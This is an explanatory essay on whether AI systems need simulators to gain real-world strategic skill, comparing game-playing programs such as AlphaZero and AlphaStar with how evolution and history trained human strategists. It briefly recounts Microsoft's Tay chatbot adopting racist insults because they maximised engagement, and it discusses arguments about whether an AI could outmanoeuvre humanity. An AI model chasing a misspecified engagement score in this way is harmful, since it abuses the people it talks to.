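# Evolution and recorded history as the training behind human strategic skill

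## The simulator objection and the example of human strategists

The strongest game-playing programs learned by playing millions of games inside a simulator, an artificial copy of a task in which an agent can act, fail and start again easily, with known rules and a clear score. Wars, elections and business deals have no such copy. Some researchers conclude that the superhuman skill of AI in games will not carry over to real strategy, an argument called the simulator objection. A common reply is that human commanders, politicians and company founders became capable strategists without a simulator. The counterargument is that natural selection and thousands of years of real conflict were the humans' training.

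Judging that exchange takes some knowledge of what a simulator does for a learner, and the game programs show it most plainly.

### How the programs learned

In self-play, an agent improves by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) recounts that Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program in the 1950s that learned partly this way, and that Gerald Tesauro, also of IBM, did the same for backgammon in the 1990s. An equally strong opponent is useful because even a small change in play can change who wins, so the result of a game provides information about the change.

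AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, is the cleanest case. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of a game and no advice on how to play well. A neural network looks at a position and produces two things: a probability for each possible move (p) and a forecast of the final result (v). Before each move the program plays out 800 short simulations from the current position, guided by the network, and these yield a better set of move probabilities (π). It picks its move from those, for both sides. When the game ends, the rules fix the result z at −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to make this quantity small:

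(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result, the second pulls the network's first guess towards the moves that the search preferred, and the third keeps the parameters from growing too large. Play is random at the start. After each improvement, the network plays the next games, where it makes the search better and so gets better moves to imitate.

In 2017 AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess in nine hours, 24 million of shogi (Japanese chess) in twelve, and 21 million of Go in thirty-four, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. The chess training ran at roughly 1,400 games a second, and a person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play as many. The program overtook Stockfish, then a world-champion chess engine, after four hours. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports a longer evaluation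 in which the program won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish and lost six. Even 44 million games cover only a tiny fraction of the possible chess positions, which the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) puts at around 10⁴⁷, so the network had to generalise to positions it had not met.

StarCraft II is closer to war, because two players gather resources, build armies and fight on a map they can only partly see, and a single match involves thousands of decisions. In early 2018 Quanta Magazine described it as a game AI could not yet win. That December DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. Each agent had played up to 200 years of games in 14 days, according to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019). The full version, which DeepMind (2019) announced in October, trained for 44 days. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals,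 Babuschkin and colleagues, describes twelve agents training in a league, each with 16,000 matches running at once. The resulting system ranked above 99.8% of rated human players, which is top human level but not out of human reach.

AlphaStar, however, first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, which Vinyals and colleagues found critical. In a shortened test, agents with full use of human data reached a rating of 1,540, while agents without any reached 149. They explain that an agent that has learned to fight with ground units does worse at first whenever it tries aircraft, and that random trial is very unlikely to find the thousands of correct steps needed to make aircraft worthwhile. So in the most warlike of these games, at least with the methods of 2019, the simulator was not enough without a record of past human play.

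Newer agents can be trained with less help. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a simpler strategy game with hidden information, using plain self-play and only the win or loss as reward. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The simulator can run at more than 40 million frames per second on one processor.

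### What a simulator supplies

Six properties did the work in these cases. The table sets AlphaZero's chess training beside a war and a business negotiation.

| Property | AlphaZero's chess training | A war | A business negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 1,400 games a second | Months or years to an outcome | Days to months |
| Low cost of failure | A little electricity | Lives, territory, sometimes the state | Usually one lost deal |
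| Restarts | Any position, as often as needed | None | None, since the other side remembers |
| Parallel runs | Thousands of chips at once | Almost none | Some, for a firm with many similar deals |
| Faithful rules | Exact and complete | No complete rulebook | Known law, unknown people |
| Clear score | −1, 0 or +1 | Often disputed for decades | Price is clear, goodwill is not |

A war lacks all six. A negotiation lacks fewer of them. A large retailer haggling with hundreds of suppliers gets a fair number of results, fairly quickly and at fairly low cost, but it cannot undo an insulting offer and start over with the same supplier.

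A simulator can hide information as easily as it can show it, so hidden information does not belong on the list, although it often comes up. Noam Brown, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quanta Magazine that most real strategic interactions involve hidden information and that AI researchers had neglected it. But his own poker program Libratus, built with Tuomas Sandholm, had already beaten four professionals in January 2017, and StarCraft hides most of the map.

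A simulator cannot easily copy how people behave. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Two programs trained against each other should settle on accepting any positive offer, but real people turn down offers they find insulting. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) uses this case, along with the negotiation game Diplomacy, to argue that self-play without human data may fail to produce an agent that does well with humans. The agent would have learned to play against programs that don't respond as people do.

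A clear score can also measure the wrong thing. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, gave Quanta Magazine the example of Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016 with the objective of engaging people. Tay came to use racist insults because they engaged people most, and Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day. A government that scored its wars by ground taken could make a similar mistake.

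### The objection, step by step

Put together from its better-known statements, the argument runs as follows.

1. Self-play reached superhuman skill where an exact copy of the task existed. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student at Berkeley working on robot arms, told Quanta Magazine that all the results came from "settings where you can perfectly simulate the world".
2. It needed that copy, because nothing else supplies millions of complete trials.
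3. Nobody has such a copy of war, politics or business. A program can learn an approximate one from data (a world model), but Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, saw "a huge difference" between a true model and a learned one when the reality is complex.
4. Practice in the real world cannot fill the gap, because real trials are few, slow, expensive and impossible to replay.
5. So the method that produced superhuman game play will not produce superhuman strategists in those fields.

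*AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing*, by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, makes the fullest case for the fourth step. It argues against the fear that an AI with long-term goals could outmanoeuvre humanity, partly on the grounds that learning over long horizons is difficult. Suppose an agent takes H actions, each with some chance q of leading to a dead end, and learns only at the end whether they worked. Its chance of reaching a meaningful result is (1 − q)^H, which shrinks exponentially as H grows. If q is 2%, for example, a 50-step plan avoids a dead end about 36 times in 100, and a 500-step plan about once in 24,000. A program that can play 44 million games would still reach the end of the longer plan about 1,800 times, but a government would almost certainly never reach it. Barak and Edelman add that a player can return to an earlier position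 in a game and try another move, which is impossible in the real world.

The arithmetic is sound, but it applies to a learner that gets no feedback until the end, and real strategists get plenty along the way. A lost battle or a bad quarter's sales is a partial result, and each one shortens the effective horizon. Partial results can also mislead, since a side can win its battles and still lose the war. AlphaStar's trouble with aircraft was the same obstacle in a simulator, and recorded human experience got the agent past it. Barak and Edelman say only that the signal "may" shrink exponentially.

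They also make a separate argument that people often confuse with this one. In complex systems, they write, prediction gets worse further into the future until the best model does no better than a rule of thumb, as with weather forecasts beyond a couple of weeks. Extra intelligence would then help little with long-range strategy. An "AI advisor" whose proposals people can check against a measure such as market share would be useful, but an "AI CEO" whose ten-year plan people had to take on trust would not have much advantage. As evidence they cite Swedish army entrance tests, in which the chief executives of large firms scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average and doctors about 1.2.

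Those scores could be read as showing that a strategist doesn't need to be brilliant, but they reflect which people get which jobs, so they are weak evidence about an intellect far outside the human range. Even if the argument holds, it limits the value of strategic skill, however a strategist acquired it, and doesn't address the simulator objection, which is about how anyone could acquire that skill at all.

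### A strong version and a practical one

The objection comes in two strengths, and evidence against one may leave the other standing.

The strong version of the objection is that strategic skill beyond the human level requires a simulator. This is a claim about what is possible, so one clear case of such skill acquired without a simulator would refute it.

The practical version of the objection is that real outcomes can teach, but without a simulator the feedback is too slow and too expensive. Bits and Bobs' *The long pole of runaway AI is an accurate simulation of the world* (2025) describes the feedback cycles without an accurate simulation as "eons" from the point of view of the AI in training. An answer to this version has to address quantities such as the number of real trials a learner needs and the time each takes, as well as who bears the losses from failures.

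The spread of AI skill fits the practical version fairly well. When Barak and Edelman wrote, GPT-3 was the standard example of a language model, and they could still say that reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) had had very limited success outside games. That claim is now out of date, since researchers apply self-play to software engineering, for instance. But software already has most of the six properties, because a program can run its code, see whether the tests pass and try again within seconds.

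### The human counterexample and the rejoinder

People seem to learn strategy without a simulator. A general may fight only a dozen battles in a career, and a founder may start only three companies. Some still become very good at it by trying something, seeing what happens and adjusting.

The example of human strategists does not by itself refute the strong version of the simulator objection, which concerns skill beyond the human level. The argument also needs the claim that if a brain can get this far on a few decades of ordinary experience, it is hard to see why a machine should need a simulator to get further.

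The gap in experience between people and AI systems is certainly large. Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker reads or hears about 2 million tokens (word fragments) a year, while they expected future AI systems to train on about a trillion, which would take a worker half a million years to take in. (They give the figure as 5 million years, apparently a division error.) People are sample efficient, meaning they need little experience to reach a given level of skill.

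Part of the explanation may be that people plan in abstractions. The robotics researcher Stein (2018), in *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World*, points out that AlphaZero has to construct each future board exactly, whereas a person leaving a building during a fire alarm thinks "door, hall, stairs" and ignores individual footsteps. Planning at that level makes an exact simulator much less necessary. This does not explain where the useful abstractions came from, a question Stein also raises about machines.

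People also use some artificial practice. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, used the uneven spread of early chess computers to test whether a machine could stand in for scarce human training partners. They found that it could and that players improved, though the substitute was imperfect because the machines did not make the odd mistakes that human opponents make. People therefore benefit from a simulator when they have one, but chess players are a special case, and no comparable machine has been available to someone learning to run a country.

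The rejoinder is that humans were already trained. For a very long time, people and their ancestors competed, formed alliances, deceived one another and fought. Those who did it badly left fewer descendants, and groups that did it badly lost wars or copied their neighbours. Modern strategists inherit the results, both in their brains and in books. On this view, natural selection and past conflict gave human strategists a hidden training, comparable to AlphaZero's practice games.

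The training behind human strategic skill involves two kinds of learning at different speeds, and sheepdogs are a familiar example of both. In the outer loop, shepherds bred from the dogs that herded well over many generations, so a young collie today will crouch and circle sheep before anyone has taught it to. In the inner loop, a farmer spends a year or two teaching one dog the whistles and the layout of the fields. The outer loop changes the learner through selection, while the inner loop changes what the learner knows within its lifetime. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* extends the scheme beyond biology and treats markets, too, as an outer loop around the planning inside firms.

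Everyone agrees that humans have both loops, but there are three positions on what the outer loop contributed to strategy. The first is that humans were trained after all, so they are not a counterexample and the simulator objection stands. The second is that evolution produced a good learner rather than a stock of strategies, so people learn most strategic skill within their lifetimes. The third is that humans did have hidden training, but it took place in the world, with real losses, so real-world feedback (information from actual results about what works) can take the place of a simulator.

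## The case that humans were trained and are no counterexample

People who think humans were trained argue that a general who has fought a dozen battles has more than those twelve examples to draw on, because evolution and recorded history supplied earlier training. AlphaZero could beat an opponent it had never played because it had already practiced over 44 million games. On this view, the general's battles likewise only complete training that was mostly done before them.

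The argument holds only if fast learning depends on what the learner already brings to the task, and if what people bring to strategy comes from past competition. The first claim is much easier to show than the second.

### What a fast learner brings

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much of people's speed at learning video games comes from priors, the assumptions a learner has before seeing any data from a task. They began with a small game in which a robot climbs ladders and avoids fire to reach a princess. Forty people played it without instructions and finished in just under a minute, using about 3,000 inputs. Another forty played a version with meaningless textures in place of the pictures and needed about two minutes and 6,500 inputs. A learning program took about 4 million inputs on either version.

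The main experiment used a larger game with a key, a door, spikes and an enemy. A new group of 120 people played each version.

| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background that hides which surfaces can be walked on or climbed | 4.7 | 10.7 |
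| Misleading pictures, such as coins and ice cream for dangers | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Confusing background, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual cues about objects hidden together | 20 | 40 |

In the last version, people wandered almost at random, and so many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. Slow players were presumably the most likely to quit, so the 20-minute figure may understate how much this version slowed people down.

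Dubey and colleagues ran a learning program on altered versions of the smaller game to check whether the altered screens were simply harder for any learner to read. The program did about as well without meaningful pictures, distinct objects or recognisable platforms. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of neural network has a built-in assumption that similar patches of an image mean similar things. That assumption is a prior, as human players have, but the program's designers supplied it.

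A June 2026 essay on the discussion forum LessWrong uses these results to argue that most comparisons between people and AI systems are unfair, because they compare a person already shaped by evolution and childhood with a network that starts from random settings. A teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours is adjusting a system that has had nearly two decades of training, whereas AlphaStar, by the essay's estimate, needed about 13,300 years of self-play in addition to the human games it learned from. A commenter adds that when researchers gave a program hand-written assumptions about objects, physics, agents and goals, it learned Atari-style games nearly as efficiently as people do.

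All this is good evidence that fast learning depends on priors, but much weaker evidence that evolution supplied them. The players were adults, and the experiments do not separate what they inherited from what they learned as children. People have to learn that keys open doors, for example. A basic notion of objects is a better candidate for inheritance, since infants show it at two months, while grouping things by similarity appears at three to five months and quick recognition of particular objects at 18 to 24 months. Dubey and colleagues point out that the earlier a prior appears in childhood, the more its loss hurt their players' performance. Early appearance fits inheritance, but infants could also have learned about objects in their first two months. The experiments also did not test the assumptions people make about other minds, which a strategist needs far more than the ability to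 recognize ladders.

If most of these priors come from childhood, people were trained by living in the world. That would give little support to the view that learning strategy from real experience takes too much time and too many resources.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose views the essay disputes, doubts that childhood experience explains the gap. Byrnes argues in the comments that no known general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive a real car in 30 hours. Blind and deafblind people are also about as capable as anyone else, except where the missing sense matters directly, so large amounts of sensory data can't be the main explanation. The remaining explanation is something in how the brain is built, which could be inherited assumptions, as the trained-humans view requires, or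 a better way of learning, as Byrnes believes.

### Rivals who get cleverer together

The strongest case that evolution trained humans as strategists comes from their dealings with other people. In *The social function of intellect*, Humphrey (1976) observed that apes reason impressively in laboratories but seem to have little use for reasoning in the wild. The gorillas Humphrey had watched for two months in the Virunga mountains had plenty of food, few predators and not much to do. Even the cleverer practical skills, such as chimpanzees' use of probes to get termites out of a mound, come from trial and error or from copying an older animal. Natural selection doesn't usually maintain an ability that takes a lot of resources and has no use, so Humphrey asked what the apes' reasoning was for.

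Humphrey's answer was the other members of the group. An animal depends on its group for protection and learning, so it benefits from keeping the group together, but it also benefits from outmanoeuvring other members. It has to predict what its companions will do, from evidence that keeps changing, while they try to predict what it will do. Humphrey compares this to chess, where accumulated knowledge isn't enough and a player has to look ahead through a branching tree of moves and replies.

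The idea that life in complex groups was a main driver of primate and human intelligence is now called the social brain hypothesis. It is also called the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, after a 1988 collection by the psychologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten that included Humphrey's paper. Despite that name, it covers making alliances and patching up quarrels as well as deceit. Researchers still argue over whether group life or diet did more to enlarge primate brains.

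If the hypothesis is right, when outwitting rivals leads to more offspring, those offspring grow up among cleverer rivals, because an animal's rivals belong to its own breeding community. Tricks that worked on one generation stop working on later ones. Humphrey calls this a ratchet and expects it to continue until cleverness becomes a burden, probably because settling social disputes takes too much time away from finding food.

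### How close this comes to self-play

Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, compare this arms race to the training of game-playing programs. Lasting relationships make it worthwhile to trade favours, which lets individuals benefit by cheating. It then becomes useful to spot cheats, and cheats benefit from being hard to spot. The competitors create increasingly hard challenges for one another, an effect AI researchers call an autocurriculum.

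Self-play also depends on well-matched opponents, since a beginner who trained only against a grandmaster would never win and so never learn which moves were good. A troop of apes provides opponents of about the right skill at every stage, without anyone arranging it.

The amount of practice in human evolution can also look sufficient, even compared with AlphaZero's total. *Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior* (Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2020) describes a hypothesised turning point in human evolution in East Africa about 7 million years ago. At 25 years a generation, that is 280,000 rounds of selection. If 10,000 individuals bred in each generation (a round number for illustration), there were 2.8 billion lives, each with thousands of encounters with rivals and allies.

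But the lives provided much less information than the games did. AlphaZero could learn from every move, whereas natural selection gets roughly one number per life, the count of surviving offspring, which depends on disease, drought and luck as well as cunning. The LessWrong essay therefore counts a lifetime as a single trial. The individual learned from the thousands of encounters within that lifetime, but without a culture to pass them on, most of those lessons were lost when the individual died. The genome can also store only a limited amount of information about strategy.

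Group life also differs from chess in a way that supports the trained-humans view. In chess, one player's gain is the other's loss. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues report that in two-player contests of this kind, the strategies worth playing shrink to a small set as skill rises. These strategies beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and the players stop meeting anything new. Group life mixes competition with cooperation, and a rival may later be needed as an ally, so new situations can keep arising. That arguably makes it better preparation for politics than any two-player game. But Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues don't think social rivalry is enough by itself, since groups can also settle into a stable pattern. They credit human inventiveness to several pressures acting together.

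Ancestral competition had some of the six properties of a simulator and lacked others. Many lives ran in parallel, and the rules were perfectly faithful because the competition took place in the real world. But a trial took decades, failure could be fatal, and nobody could replay a lost fight. The score was clear enough, but it measured reproduction rather than strategic skill. So humans may have had an enormous amount of training that was nothing like AlphaZero's. Anyone who uses that training to defend the simulator objection has to explain why such a slow and dangerous process worked at all.

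### Strategic instincts

If past competition trained human strategists, it should have affected how leaders decide, and Dominic Johnson claims to have found such effects. The University of Oxford's page *Dominic Johnson* lists doctorates in evolutionary biology and political science, and Johnson's book *Strategic Instincts* (2020) combines the two fields. Johnson argues that several cognitive biases evolved because they led to good decisions, and that they still can. Political scientists usually treat cognitive biases as flaws that lead to bad policy and war.

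The argument starts from the fact that some mistakes do more harm than others. A smoke alarm that goes off over burnt toast is a nuisance, but one that misses a fire can let a house burn down. People therefore accept frequent false alarms so that they miss fewer fires. Natural selection could bias judgement in the same way, toward the less harmful mistake, and an animal with that bias would outlive one with more accurate beliefs.

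*Leveraging evolved instincts* (Blumstein 2021) is a favourable review of Johnson's book by a biologist who had worked with him before. The book covers three biases, each with a main historical case. Overconfidence kept George Washington fighting through a run of disasters that would have persuaded a more realistic commander to stop. The fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining other people's actions by their motives and one's own by circumstances, makes people quick to see threats. Johnson thinks Neville Chamberlain needed more of this bias when dealing with Hitler in the late 1930s. Favouring one's own group and despising the enemy helped Americans fight together in the Pacific in the Second World War, but also led to atrocities and the internment of Japanese Americans.

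These cases are suggestive, but the losers often had the same biases. British leaders were also overconfident about the American rebels. Johnson argues that they lost because they were too dismissive to press their advantage and their field commanders lacked confidence. Overconfidence also prolonged the First World War, and group loyalty prolonged Japan's resistance in the Second. A handful of cases can't settle much if victories are attributed to a bias and defeats to something else. It is useful to have a theory of when the bias should help.

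### When overconfidence pays

*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2011) models two individuals who meet over a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that individual gets r without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each loses an amount c, and the stronger gets r. If neither claims it, both get nothing.

Write θᵢ for an individual's true strength and θⱼ for the opponent's. The individual misjudges the opponent by an error ν and may also misjudge itself by a bias k. It claims the resource when

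θᵢ + k > θⱼ + ν

A positive k means overconfidence, a negative k means underconfidence, and k = 0 means an accurate view of oneself. In the simplest version, ν is equally likely to be +ε or −ε, and k can be +ε, 0 or −ε.

Suppose a single overconfident individual, with k = +ε, appears in an unbiased population. It behaves differently from the others in only two kinds of encounter.

- It is stronger than its opponent by less than ε. An unbiased individual would claim half the time, but the overconfident one always does. The opponent claims half the time, so an extra claim is worth r − c/2 on average.
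- It is weaker by between ε and 2ε. An unbiased individual would never claim, but the overconfident one does so half the time. The opponent always claims and wins, so an extra claim costs c.

If the two kinds of encounter are equally common, overconfidence is beneficial on average when r − c/2 is larger than c, that is, when r/c is above 3/2. If the prize (r) is worth 20 and the harm from a fight (c) is 10, each extra claim gains 15 in the first kind of encounter and loses 10 in the second. If the prize is worth 12, the gain falls to 7 and the loss is still 10.

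The same calculation shows that underconfidence is an advantage when r/c is below 1/3. Between 1/3 and 3/2, an unbiased population can persist. When errors follow a bell curve instead of taking just two values, the threshold above which overconfidence is an advantage falls to about 0.7. Overconfidence can then help even when a fight would do more harm than the prize is worth, because many overconfident claims go unchallenged.

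No individual in the model has to understand any of this. Those with the wrong k leave fewer offspring, and after enough generations the population behaves as though someone had worked out the odds. This is a very pure form of hidden training, and it needs no simulator. But it produces only one setting on a scale from timid to bold, which is far less than knowing how to conduct a campaign.

The bias appears when people play war games. In a 2006 experiment by Johnson and colleagues, volunteers led fictional countries in a dispute over diamonds. The players overestimated how well they would do, and the more overconfident ones were more likely to attack without provocation. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more. Higher testosterone was associated with higher expectations across the whole group but not within either sex, so the association may only have reflected other differences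 between men and women. Johnson said at the time that the players who expected to do best tended to do worst. The experiment is therefore evidence that the bias exists but not that it is useful, at least for individuals in a laboratory game.

University of Bath's *Why evolution made us overconfident* presents a rival explanation of the origin of overconfidence, from a study by the economists Chris Dawson and David de Meza. They compare self-belief to a peacock's tail. Overconfidence leads to harmful mistakes, but able people make fewer of them. Only they can be very overconfident without suffering too much harm, so others can take overconfidence as a sign of ability. The economists add that people talk boldly but that loss aversion makes them act cautiously. If they are right, evolution trained people to impress potential allies and mates, and their conduct in war is partly a side effect.

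### Instincts fitted to small raids

An evolved instinct works less well the more the conditions in which someone uses it differ from those that shaped it. Biologists call this evolutionary mismatch. Even a correct account of how ancestral conflict trained human minds may therefore explain little about success in modern war or government.

Johnson and Fowler accept that overconfidence helps in one-on-one competition but not to the same degree in large, complex societies, as Discover's *Overestimating Your Own Abilities May Be an Evolutionary Boost* reports. They compare it to the craving for calories, which was useful when food was scarce and is often harmful now. In their model, individuals also become more overconfident when they know less about their opponents. Discover's *Evolved for Arrogance* draws the worrying conclusion that leaders, who now have far more powerful weapons than stones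 and spears, may be most grandiose when they are least certain.

In the model, the advantage of boldness can disappear quickly. Boldness helped when the prize was worth 20 and the loss from fighting was 10. If better weapons raise that loss to 40 and the prize stays the same, an extra claim gains nothing on average against a slightly weaker opponent and loses 40 against a clearly stronger one. Natural selection needs many generations to adjust k, but the losses from war have multiplied within a single lifetime.

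A small experiment by Dubey and colleagues shows the same thing in video-game players. They built a game with a robot, a princess and some rewards hidden in what looked like empty space. Thirty people assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

Johnson has a partial answer. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) moves the question from individuals to countries, using a computer model in which simulated states attack and absorb one another. Overconfident states came to dominate. They attempted more conquests, more often joined in against a weak state that then had to split its defences, and took on winnable fights that cautious states avoided. So boldness can remain an advantage when the contestants are large. But these states live by conquest, so we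 can't infer from the model whether overconfidence helps where wars are rarer, allies intervene and a victor may have to govern a hostile population. Blumstein illustrates that last difficulty with the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where the coalition could expect to beat the Iraqi army but vastly underestimated how hard a lasting peace would be.

A better defence is that some parts of strategy have changed less than others. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier explain that natural selection tends to favour inborn behaviour where conditions stay constant and flexible behaviour where they vary. Leaders still have to judge whether a rival is bluffing, hold a coalition together and notice when an ally is about to defect, and people who lived before there were cities would have faced the same problems. Evolution could well have trained humans to handle them, and a president's skill at them isn't evidence that anyone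 can learn to do so from a few decades of experience.

No ancestor practised managing supply lines, using air power or running a central bank, yet some people have become good at these things. Humans remain a counterexample for these skills unless the missing training came from somewhere other than the genes. The obvious candidate is what earlier generations learned and passed on.

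## The case that evolution built a learner, not a stock of strategies

Natural selection may have given people a good way of learning and a set of drives, leaving them to learn nearly all their strategy after birth. If so, someone who runs a central bank well needed no hidden training, and humans still count against the simulator objection. A founder who became shrewd over three companies would have learned from those companies' real results, plus some schooling and advice, and a machine that learned equally well could do the same.

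### A search for a learning method

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI as broadly capable as people), Steven Byrnes compares the human genome to the code engineers write to train a game-playing program. Evolution corresponds to the engineers, a person's lifetime to the training run, and the adult to the finished program. AlphaZero's 44 million games would then correspond to a childhood and a career, not to millions of years of ancestral conflict.

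Natural selection can test a learning method only over a whole lifetime. A child is born with a slightly different brain, learns about the world from scratch, and goes on to have more or fewer children than others do. Those children must also learn from scratch. Pretraining, in which a language model learns from an enormous body of text before anyone uses it, is different because each adjustment builds on the knowledge already in the network.

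Byrnes thinks people are born with instincts but almost no knowledge, by which he means a web of linked concepts used to predict and plan. One reason is that the genome is far too small to hold what an adult brain holds. Another is that inherited knowledge would weaken the pressure to learn. If a learner's success depends on answering questions about a biology textbook, then the more of the book it knows at the start, the less it gains from being able to read. Since the genome couldn't supply the knowledge people needed, those who did well were the ones who could learn it.

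He also argues that good learning methods rest on a few very general principles, such as that patterns recur and that things are often made of other things. These principles hold on a stock exchange as well as on a savannah, so a method based on them would keep working in conditions our ancestors never faced.

If this is right, our ancestors' lives served to develop the learner, and a machine wouldn't have to repeat them. Engineers developed aircraft by studying wings and air, not by breeding generations of prototypes. The human example shows that such a learning method exists, but brains are much harder to study than wings, and Byrnes accepts that nobody yet knows how the cortex learns.

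### What the drives contribute

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, Byrnes proposes that more than 90% of the brain by volume, including the cortex, starts out producing signals no more useful than random ones. He doesn't think this makes the newborn brain a blank slate. Genes still determine how these parts learn, how they connect and how quickly they change, and the rest of the brain, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, works from birth. A mouse's brainstem, for example, has a circuit that detects approaching birds and connects directly to one that makes the mouse run.

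A hypothetical songbird shows how inheritance and learning could combine. The bird inherits an ability to judge what a good song sounds like, but no instructions for singing one. It tries out sounds and keeps the better ones until it can sing. A politician could similarly inherit a liking for status and a dread of exclusion, and learn by trial and error how to win a nomination.

Some inherited mechanisms do concern conflict. Byrnes cites a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes a mouse more aggressive if it keeps winning fights. The circuit is close to a single adjustable number, much like the bias k in Johnson and Fowler's model, so Byrnes's view leaves room for inherited overconfidence.

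Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, thinks inherited emotions may matter a great deal. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man still spoke well and solved puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suspects that emotions influence the brain's value function, which estimates partway through a task how well it is going, as when a chess player loses a piece and knows before the game ends that something went wrong.

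That would help with Barak and Edelman's long plans, which are nearly impossible to learn from if the only feedback comes at the end. A finance minister who feels uneasy in the second month of a policy has a signal years before the final result. Sutskever was recalling a single case he had read about, so this is more a suggestion than a finding. He also thinks emotions mostly work well in the modern world because they are simple.

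The evidence for Byrnes's division of the brain is mixed, and he isn't sure how many neuroscientists share his view. The cortex has a broadly similar structure throughout, although it handles vision, language and planning, which makes sense if one learning method does all these jobs with different inputs. Experiments on newborns are harder to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns who stick out their tongues are imitating adults, because flashing lights and bursts of music also make them do it. Slightly older babies may have learned a behavior rather than been born with it, since even a three-month-old has been awake for about 4 million seconds.

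### Why pretraining doesn't close the gap

Patel made his own version of the argument in June 2026, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He suggests that evolution found the right hyperparameters and loss functions, and that the equivalent of training a network's parameters still happens within a lifetime. A loss function is a formula whose value training reduces, and hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training begins. In AlphaZero, the loss function is the three-term training formula, the constant c in it is a hyperparameter, and the parameters θ hold what the network learned from its games. On Patel's view, evolution supplied the counterparts of the formula and c, while someone who believes that humans were trained as strategists thinks it also supplied much of the counterpart of θ.

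Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens before adulthood and a leading AI model takes in tens to hundreds of trillions, an even wider gap in experience than Barak and Edelman estimate. By the LessWrong essay's reasoning, this comparison leaves out evolution, which the model also has to make up for.

Patel's second point accepts that reply for the sake of argument. If pretraining makes up for evolution, a pretrained model should be able to learn its next skill with about as little teaching and practice as an educated adult needs. But AI companies hire hundreds of experts for each skill, even one as narrow as converting old documents into polished Word files. These experts write examples and marking schemes and explain their reasoning. An educated adult doesn't need nearly that many teachers to learn a new programming language. A model may also attempt each task hundreds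 or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

This is a good argument because it doesn't depend on how much evolution contributed. But companies buy more data than the minimum a model needs, and Patel himself explains that they can afford to because they spread the cost of training over billions of uses. Pretraining on text may also be a poor substitute for what people get from evolution and childhood. A model could then need more examples because its priors are worse, as we would expect if the trained-humans view were right.

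Another possible explanation is that brains are simply bigger. Larger networks need less data to reach the same performance, and the brain has around 100 trillion connections, against roughly 5 trillion parameters in a leading model by Patel's estimate. He tests this with a formula from research on how language models improve with size:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's prediction error, N is its number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. The other letters are constants. With the usual values of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the most efficient use of a given amount of computing makes the N term about 0.82 times as large as the D term. An infinitely large network would eliminate the N term. The D term could then grow to 1.82 times its size without increasing the error, so the network could reach the same error with about 8.5 times less data (1.82^(1/0.28)).

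Patel rounds this to 10 and puts the human advantage between thousands and millions. Size can't make up that difference, at least in today's kinds of networks. Something else about people must explain it, but we can't tell from the formula whether that is a better learning method or better priors.

### Skills that no ancestor needed

Novel skills can help distinguish those two explanations. Sutskever told Patel that evolution probably helped people a lot with vision, hearing and movement, which animals have needed for hundreds of millions of years. He remembers that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, though he had spent most of his time at home. An inherited prior could explain that. But people also quickly and reliably learn mathematics and programming, which barely existed until recently. Sutskever takes this as a sign that people "might have just better machine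 learning, period."

Patel gives the similar example of a person learning to operate an unfamiliar robot arm within hours. Byrnes uses rocket engineering. Byrnes grants that our ancestors' toolmaking and animal tracking were a bit like engineering, but only in ways so general that they amount to principles like "patterns recur". A prior that broad is hard to distinguish from a learning method.

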